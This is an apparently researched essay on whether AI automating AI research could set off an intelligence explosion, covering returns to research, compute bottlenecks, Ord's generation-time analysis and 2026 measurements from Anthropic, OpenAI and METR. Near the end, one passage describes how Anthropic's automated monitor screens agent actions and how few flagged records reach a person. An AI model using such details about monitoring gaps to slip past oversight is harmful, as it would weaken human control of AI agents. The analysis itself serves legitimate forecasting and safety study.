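Tadepalli extends the research equation by dividing research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. AI can do some of them, and its share grows as it improves but never reaches 100 percent. Research accelerates only if AI becomes efficient quickly enough and the remaining human share also shrinks quickly enough. Greater efficiency alone is not enough because people still slow the tasks that AI can't do. Expanding the range of tasks AI can do is not enough on its own either, because a fixed number of computers has to cover more tasks.

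To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, he uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks that an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Given his estimate of how work is spread across short and long tasks, each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in task length to better software. This gives a returns figure of 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency looks like the tighter limit.

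That conclusion depends on task length being a good measure of difficulty. Choosing a research direction may take an expert only an hour, yet it might be harder to automate than a week of programming. If such tasks remain with people, the human share of the work could stop shrinking while the measured task length keeps growing.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible range of each input. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the sets. Only the capability condition held in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. He stresses that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

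### Computing power for experiments

Research also needs computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of it by thinking harder, for example by designing better experiments or running smaller ones.

They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how much companies change their mix of labour and computing power when relative prices change. If wages double relative to the price of computing and the elasticity is 2.58, companies use six times as much computing power per worker as before. If the elasticity is zero, the mix doesn't change, because each worker needs a fixed amount of computing power.

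If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power limits research effort, however much labour is added. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5, equal weight on the two inputs and equal starting amounts, even unlimited labour would only double research effort. With an elasticity below 1, a software-driven explosion would require progress to accelerate with a fixed human workforce, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can make up for scarce computing power, and the result depends on the returns ratio.

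Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two contradictory answers:

- When they measured computing power in total, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour and computing power were easy to substitute for each other.
- When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

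The answers conflict because computing became much cheaper while the largest models became much bigger. The price of computing power fell relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as we would expect if computing can replace labor. But the price of one full-scale experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests they had no good alternative.

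We can't determine from the data which measure is right. The staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu filled many gaps in the wage data from job advertisements and similar sources. Their weakest data are for research computing. They relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that fraction to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second answer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Using the wrong fraction would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

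The first answer also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the critical value. They nevertheless describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried.

If full-scale experiments turn out to be essential, better methods might still get around the bottleneck. Researchers already predict how a large model will perform by training much smaller ones. An AI that made those predictions more reliable would allow more useful experiments on the same computers. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed because small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but research could also make them more informative.

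### How strong the loop is now

The returns ratio tells us what would happen if AI systems did all of the research. To find out whether the loop already amplifies itself, we also need to know how much each improvement in AI helps research today. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

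They set the return to research, which is the returns ratio, at 1 because efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate that doubling a model's efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, growth sustains itself only if those points double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 percent.

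They compared this with the record of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would require a speed-up of roughly ten times. The product is about 0.56. If these numbers were right, feedback would multiply the effect of additional people and computers about 2.3 times, but progress would not accelerate without them.

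Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger. The first part of this conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8 percent a point, and a gain of 9 percent would be enough. However, the fourfold speed-up is the staff's opinion of their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes only what people do with AI, while research effort includes computing power. If research effort only doubled, the gain would be 4 percent a point, which is below the threshold even with the higher return.

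The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average would obscure. In a hypothetical case where the first 12 points doubled staff productivity and the last four doubled it again, the recent gain would be 19 percent per point. A recent rise is plausible because early coding assistants saved little time and later ones can do whole tasks. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

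Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, also say that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite the same calculation, so their agreement is not independent evidence. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers who made the calculation call it "very loose" and a first draft. They have not found overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

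The loop could also pass the threshold for only a short time. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" in a model where AI is good at improving some algorithms but no help with others. If AI can improve only a program that uses half of a chip's capacity, the overall gain is at most a factor of two, and then the other parts hold back progress. Alternatively, AI might get steadily better at improving AI, where tests give quick results, without improving as much at other things. A company's algorithmic progress could then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy.

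### Physical limits

Thorstad's remaining objection is that nothing physical can accelerate forever. Chips can't shrink below the size of atoms, and data centres need electricity and land. This objection applies less to software, which can improve without new hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report that, over seven years, better algorithms made it 700 times cheaper to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

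But software may depend on hardware more than that figure suggests. Some algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they make full use of the computing power available for training. In that case, a laboratory that stopped adding computers would eventually stop progressing, even if its AI systems kept producing good ideas. Data may also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. That shortage would affect programming and mathematics less, because models can learn from attempts that a computer checks.

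Physical limits affect how far an acceleration can go more than whether it can start. Burtsev gives an example in which superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and capacity grows by about 25 percent a year. If eight times the necessary capacity exists when AGI arrives, hardware never limits the software, but if only twice as much exists, the transition starts on time and takes longer. The reproduction number is the same in both cases.

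Hardware can also become part of the loop, because more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues' extended condition adds the contribution from this economic loop to the contribution from software. If software contributed 0.56, the economic loop would have to contribute 0.44 to reach the threshold. Nobody has a good estimate of the economic loop's contribution, and data centres take years to build. In a 2026 paper cited by Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks resisted automation.

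### The experiment that would narrow the range

In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could supply much of the information about efficiency progress by publishing how much computing power they use to train each model. They could also publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

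Records can't settle the disagreement about computing power, because companies added staff, computers and larger models at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company randomly gives its research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. If teams with twice the labour made nearly as much progress as teams with twice as much of both, labour could largely replace computing power. If they made hardly more progress than ordinary teams, computing power would be a real bottleneck. The company would also have to test the teams' discoveries on its largest models, since that is where Whitfill and Wu's two answers differ.

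Giving teams extra human researchers would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI agents as a cheaper substitute. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both, although they may not know.

AI agents would also make it possible to measure the strength of the feedback loop directly. A company could give similar teams different generations of its model and the same computing budget, then compare how much they improve a training method. A 15 percent difference between neighbouring models would be easy to miss because teams vary in skill. The difference would be easier to detect between models four points apart on the capabilities index, where it would be about 75 percent at the threshold and about 41 percent at the present estimate of 9 percent a point. Repeating the comparison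 with each new model would show whether the effect was growing.

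## How the time per cycle limits the growth curve

A feedback loop can be well past the threshold for self-amplification and still be slow if each cycle takes a long time. The growth equations leave this time out and treat every gain as immediately useful. In a paper published on 28 August 2026, Ord includes the delay. He calls the time per cycle the *generation time*, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He concludes that a vertical asymptote is much harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

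### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

In the power-law equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that other equations behave differently. Growth is *super-exponential* if it eventually overtakes every exponential, and *singular* if it has a vertical asymptote. His example of growth that is super-exponential but not singular is

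dA/dt = A log A.

The percentage growth rate is proportional to log A, so it rises slowly as A grows. Each squaring of A takes the same time. If A goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 after two years and 100 million after three. After ten years it is still finite, at 1 followed by 1,024 zeros.

To find out whether a curve has an asymptote, we can add up the time it spends on each small step upwards. If f(A) is the speed of growth at level A, a step of size dA takes dA/f(A), and the whole climb from the present level A₀ to infinity takes

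t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If this total time is finite, the curve reaches infinity at that time; otherwise it never does. The speed must also stay above zero at every level, or growth would stop first. For f(A) = A², the total is 1/A₀, so the curve has a vertical asymptote. For f(A) = A log A, the time needed to reach a given level grows like log(log A), extremely slowly but without limit, so there is no asymptote.

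Replacing log A with (log A)^1.01 in the equation is enough to restore the asymptote. Ord nevertheless gives a plausible way for A log A to arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's output grows slowly with the total, in proportion to log A, because they learn from one another, then their combined output is proportional to A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same argument in 2003, and he preferred this equation because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world.

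Ord admits that super-exponential growth without an asymptote would be little more than a curiosity if it depended on such an exact formula, since growth would slow to something less dramatic if ideas got even slightly harder to find. But this kind of growth becomes much more common when improvement happens in separate cycles.

### Why a fixed generation time rules out infinity

Ord compares the cycles to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that a smooth equation describes the growth well enough. A step in AI development can take months, which makes the difference between stepped and smooth growth important.

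Let A_n be the system's capability after n cycles. The next cycle adds a gain that depends on that capability:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. The smooth version of the equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each cycle takes one unit, the stepwise version has only reached 2 by then. The next four cycles bring it to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Growth is still super-exponential, but every value is finite.

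If each cycle takes a fixed time, the growth curve can't reach infinity by any given date, however fast f grows. Only a finite number of cycles fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length above zero.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, which cites Ord's paper, reached a similar result with a smooth equation. To the research equation with AI labour, they added the assumption that an improvement immediately makes further ideas harder to find but makes the AI workforce more productive only after a fixed delay. With a returns ratio of 1.386 and no delay, their illustrative model has an asymptote after 16.65 months. They proved that any fixed delay removes the asymptote, a stronger result than the cap on amplification in Burtsev's model. With a delay of three months,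 log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which means that A is squared over each such period.

The proof assumes that every benefit of AI labour is subject to the delay. Li and colleagues warn that it doesn't cover a system with an additional, instantaneous feedback channel. Real laboratories have feedback loops of very different lengths, but even the shortest takes some time. In practice, the question is how short a loop can become and how much it can improve.

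### What has to happen for growth to be singular

Ord's theorem covers generation times that change. Let T_n be the time the nth cycle takes, and let ΔA_n be its gain in capability. Growth is singular exactly when

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

He calls the requirement on the times the Zeno condition, after the ancient Greek puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time, and the requirement on the gains the boundlessness condition. Both are necessary, because growth stays finite if the gains add up to a fixed ceiling, however many cycles there are, or if only finitely many cycles fit into the time, however large the gains.

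Suppose the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many cycles then fit into two years, so capability has an asymptote even if each cycle adds only one point. If the cycles instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit. A thousand cycles take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. There is then no asymptote, even if every cycle multiplies capability A by 2^A.

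The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the best-known example in 1985. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and the researchers are AI programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes half a year, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so computing speed would become infinite at the end of year 4.

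Now suppose that every doubling takes at least three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce the new chips. The table shows computing speed as a multiple of its starting value.

| Years from the start | Every doubling takes two years | Solomonoff's example | With a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
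| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | – | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |

The floor has no effect until three months before the asymptote. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth, though far steeper than the original. At year 3.75, someone with perfect records of computing speed couldn't tell which of the two curves they were on without knowing whether chip production could get any faster.

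The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that growth can become infinite in a finite time even if computing speed doesn't double with each generation of machines. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times add up to about 1.64 times the first one. If it is only n times as fast, their sum grows without limit. Ord regards these models as instructive but impractical, partly because each doubling of chip performance has needed more researchers and money than the last.

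### Which loop sets the pace

AI improvement involves many feedback loops, with very different lengths:

- An agent can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that gives a language model its tools and instructions, in seconds.
- Developers need weeks to months to train and release a model with new skills.
- Designing a better method for pretraining, the long first phase of a model's training, takes months.
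- Building a chip factory takes years.
- Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades.

Software can improve while chip factories stay the same, so the longest loop doesn't necessarily hold back the others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes one explosion driven by software alone, a second that also needs better chip technology, and a third that needs more chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, and chip production has the longest.

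The shortest loop sets the pace only briefly. Ord expects an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffolding to run out of improvements soon if the model inside it never changes, which is broadly what happened in the experiments with frozen models. After that, the pace is limited by the shortest loop that can keep producing gains while the slower ones stand still. At present this is probably the training of a new model. The LessWrong post *beliefs and position mid 2026* similarly argues that language models write at about 100 times human speed but, without new breakthroughs, will learn deep skills only as fast as developers release new models.

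Training could become faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. AI researchers might continue this trend, and progress might then keep accelerating. Suppose the first cycle takes six months and each new model shortens the next cycle by 10 percent. If this continued forever, infinitely many cycles would fit into five years.

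If no cycle can take less than a month, cycles stop getting shorter after 17 cycles, a little over four years from the start. Eth and Davidson's argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that long training runs prevent acceleration. But it doesn't remove the minimum cycle time, and according to Ord they don't claim that the improvements could continue indefinitely. Developers might also use a more efficient method to train a larger model in the same time, which would increase the gain per cycle without shortening the cycle.

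### From one exponential to a faster one

Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through four phases:

1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace set by human researchers.
2. AI systems do more of the research and the cycles get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time approaches its floor. Growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
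4. Improvements run out and capability levels off.

If every cycle raises capability by 40 percent, six-month cycles roughly double capability each year. If the cycles shrink to one month and stay there, capability grows about 57-fold a year. The growth rate stops rising when the cycles stop getting shorter, but it stays high.

The faster exponential depends on each cycle multiplying capability by the same factor. If each cycle only adds the same amount, growth becomes linear. The plateau could also come well below the limits of intelligence. Training data may lack the information needed for some skills, and even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another design could do with the same computers.

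The growth curve bends when cycles start getting shorter, when they stop getting shorter, and when the gains run out. None of these changes has to happen at crossover. A laboratory might spend two months of each six-month cycle on research and four on training. If AI systems take over all the research and do it ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks only to 4.2 months. With a 40 percent gain per cycle, capability then grows about 2.6-fold a year instead of doubling. Faster computers could also shorten the training runs while people still do most of the research.

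In an interview with Rob Wiblin on 2 July 2026, Ord said he thought recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. He doesn't conclude that it would be safe, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year without changing the shape of the growth curve.

### How the scale changes the curve

The shape of a growth curve also depends on how we measure capability. Progress in chess is linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds of winning. Similarly, if an AI scores 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million in successive years, its score grows super-exponentially, but the logarithm of its score is 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth. There is no agreement on which kind of scale suits intelligence in general.

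Taking logarithms can't remove an asymptote, however. If a number rises past every finite limit before a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures *similar* if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If growth is singular by one measure, it is singular by any similar measure, with the asymptote on the same date, even though growth can be exponential by one and not by the other.

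Some common measures of the same progress give growth curves with different shapes. An agent might make four mistakes in every 100 hours of work, then three, two, one and finally none. The average time between its mistakes would rise from 25 hours to 33, 50 and 100, and then become infinite. That measure has an asymptote, even though the agent has only made steady progress towards perfect reliability at one kind of work. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the original mathematical description contained an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

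METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, has the same weakness. It could become infinite just because a system never failed at the kinds of computer work METR tests. That system might still be uncreative or slow to learn, and other systems might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. METR's current test couldn't measure an infinite time horizon because its tasks only go up to about 16 hours, but Ord's objection would apply even if task length were unlimited.

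### What a steeper curve can show

These points matter for recent claims that the curve of AI progress has changed shape. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post on the blog Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee, discusses a METR study of Anthropic. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the study relies on Anthropic's own capability index and on data that outsiders can't check.

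On an index, "twice the rate" means twice as many points a year. The rate of progress has doubled only if a point near the top represents as much progress as a point lower down. If each recent point represents half as much, the speed-up disappears. Comparing the time taken to reach the same level doesn't depend on the scale. If a laboratory takes one year to reach a level that people working without AI would have reached in two, it has moved twice as fast by any measure that ranks the systems in the same order. However, we can only estimate how long people would have taken without AI.

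Even a genuine doubling could be a single jump to a faster exponential, part of a long acceleration, or the beginning of singular growth. A shrinking doubling time doesn't settle which. Suppose each cycle takes six months, and successive cycles multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half, and it can keep falling towards zero, but there can't be a vertical asymptote while each cycle takes six months. Similarly, if monthly growth rises from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, and continues in that way, growth is super-exponential but not singular.

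Li and colleagues calculated how long an almost ideal observer would need to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times. The observer sees every one, and knows the initial pace and exactly how much each improvement would increase it if growth were accelerating. The observer must decide which kind of growth is occurring, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either case.

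If each improvement raises capability by 1 percent, the observer needs 130 of them. In the accelerating case, this takes about 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the asymptote. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17.3 months, and on average only 1.7 months remain. The model has no deployment delay, so its dates aren't forecasts, and a real observer would have much less information. Still, steady progress through many small improvements would give more warning than a few large breakthroughs.

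Estimates of the returns ratio also can't show whether growth is singular, because they describe past research and the answer depends on returns at every later level as well. Ord counts a ratio above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a ratio below 1 as some evidence against it. He thinks we should also look at how the returns are changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

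Generation time is useful to track because it is measured in months and doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report it, especially for pretraining and for the later phase in which models practise on problems that a computer can check. A fall from six months to one would be evidence that the loop had changed, even if people disagreed about how much more capable the models were. The reports would also need to show what each cycle achieved, because a company could shorten its cycles just by releasing smaller improvements more often.

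## How much AI research AI systems now direct

Ord would like AI companies to report how long each cycle of improvement takes. But the figures Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 are mostly about how much of the work in each cycle their AI systems do.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, compares the growth of Claude's role to an engineer's career. A new engineer carries out a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing an export button. A more experienced engineer is given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems to work on. An AI could do nearly all of a company's work at the first level, and much of the work at the second, while people still directed the research.

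### Carrying out the work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This may be a slight underestimate, because the rest includes code that other programs generated automatically. The figure is weak evidence of how much research Claude directs, since a system can write all the code for a project that people designed.

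Anthropic also gives each new model the same test. The model receives a program that trains a small AI, and has to make the program run as fast as possible while passing a set of correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

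The comparison between models is informative, but Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 does not describe real training. The result depends on how much the starting program can be improved, and engineers have already worked hard on the programs that train the largest models. When AlphaEvolve sped up the program that trains Gemini, training time fell by only 1 percent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern," a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a member of its research organization worked. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's.

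An agent's eight hours may produce more or less than a person's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Humans also intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding six months. That share excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at 60 percent of such tasks, for example, they would complete fewer than 30 percent successfully without help.

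### Deciding what to do next

The best evidence that an AI can direct part of a research project comes from an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. The research problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model scores lower when it learns only from the weak supervisor than when it learns from correct answers, and the aim is to recover as much of that gap as possible. If the two scores were 60 and 80, for example, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap.

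Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week, while a group of Claude agents that designed every experiment and shared their findings recovered 97 percent. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, far longer than the two people, at a cost of about $18,000. Their winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a measure of their progress.

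Anthropic tried to measure judgement more directly by looking at 129 moments in real working sessions when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models only what had happened before each moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51 percent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's better in 64 percent.

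In these cases, the researcher's choice had room for improvement. In 127 others, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If one in five of a researcher's decisions had room for improvement and the rest were strong, Mythos Preview would win about 29 percent of the time overall. The test shows that newer models make better suggestions, but not that a project would go better if the model took over the decisions.

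In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues handed over more of the project, giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and those researchers had their own answers in mind. Still, the agents fell short in the research rather than the programming, which fits what the companies report about their own systems.

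OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's classification of the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. The tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning still made up a very small fraction of the text they produced.

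Planning would be a small fraction even if agents did a lot of it, because deciding to abandon a project takes one sentence and writing its code takes thousands of lines. OpenAI's own description is more informative. According to the company, people still decide what to research, which ideas and results are worth following up, and whether to expand, pause or release a system.

### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

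In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from an index that rates how far AI has automated each part of the work, on a scale by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most:

- At AL0, AI takes no part in the work.
- At AL3, AI collaborates. It can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
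- At AL4, AI leads. It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI works on its own. It finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts the solution into use.

In August, more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research work was at AL3 or above on the index, and none was at AL5. At AL4, a person still writes the prompt, so "leads" means that Claude chooses the method but not the goal. In terms of the engineer's career, 26 percent of the work has reached the second level.

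The percentage of work that an AI leads also depends on how we divide the work. Suppose a team spends Monday morning choosing between two projects and the rest of the week on the one it chose. If an AI leads everything after Monday morning, it leads 90 percent of the work by hours, even though people made the decision that all the rest depends on.

Anthropic calls the index a prototype. It built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate an AI's part in a project because the agent left a long written record, while the engineer's thinking was never written down. This error would matter less for the trend if it stayed constant, but agents wrote far more in August than in February, so it may have grown along with the real change.

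Human supervision at AL4 also has limits. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked each action before the agent took it. The monitor made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Engineers also see the results of tasks they assign, but nobody could follow most of what the agents do along the way.

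### Why code can multiply faster than progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and AI progress may have sped up even less.

Suppose a researcher has a project that takes eight days of coding and eight days of other work. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes nine days instead of 16, so she finishes it 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, she would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

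But a researcher may also switch to projects that need a lot of code, because code now takes less effort to write. In a July note, METR (2026) used standard economic models to estimate how much eight times as much code would raise her output in that case. One model multiplies coding and other work together, each raised to a power that reflects its share of her time. If she used to spend half her time coding, her output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. All of METR's models gave a factor above 2.

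METR assumed that a line of AI-written code does as much as a line from before 2025. If Claude uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the researcher's gain falls from 2.8 to 2. But METR also assumed that AI helps only with coding, so the true gain could be larger.

Progress speeds up by a smaller factor than each researcher's output increases, because research also needs computing power and ideas get duplicated. If labour and computing power count equally and computing power stays the same, the 2.8-fold increase in output per researcher raises research effort by a factor of 2.8^0.5, or 1.7. With a λ of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, these illustrative assumptions imply that eight times the code makes progress 1.4 times as fast.

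Both companies have run into bottlenecks of this kind. At Anthropic, people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, and employees came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so the record was not due to the agents alone.

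Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, rather than from rare insights, and that Claude is already good at this. If setting the direction takes only 5 percent of the work and AI makes the rest nearly instantaneous, research could go up to 20 times faster under Amdahl's law with people still in charge. Human direction may therefore slow research less than a shortage of computing power does. We have to measure how much faster progress has actually become.

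### An outside estimate of the acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most thorough measurement so far. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had access to data on training and computing power, the scores of unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true acceleration.

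METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but very uncertain about the 80 percent figure.

The attribution matters because progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-time jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic accepted an earlier bend in its own index as real but credited it to advances by human researchers. (A system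 card is the document in which a company describes a model's abilities and risks.)

METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and the first reasoning models came out partway through. METR acknowledges that growth in that period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving faster than on other tasks.

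Unreleased models had a large effect on the result. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models make that reading harder to defend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October.

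If each of these models had helped build the next, the generation time would be only a month or two. But the training runs may have overlapped, or may have continued training the same base model, so the dates alone don't show that the feedback loop has become that short.

In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. Even if they were right, we would expect the gap between 12 and 1.9 because of Amdahl's law and limited computing power. But their estimates were probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that such surveys provide little evidence about the level of risk.

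METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks to further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster.

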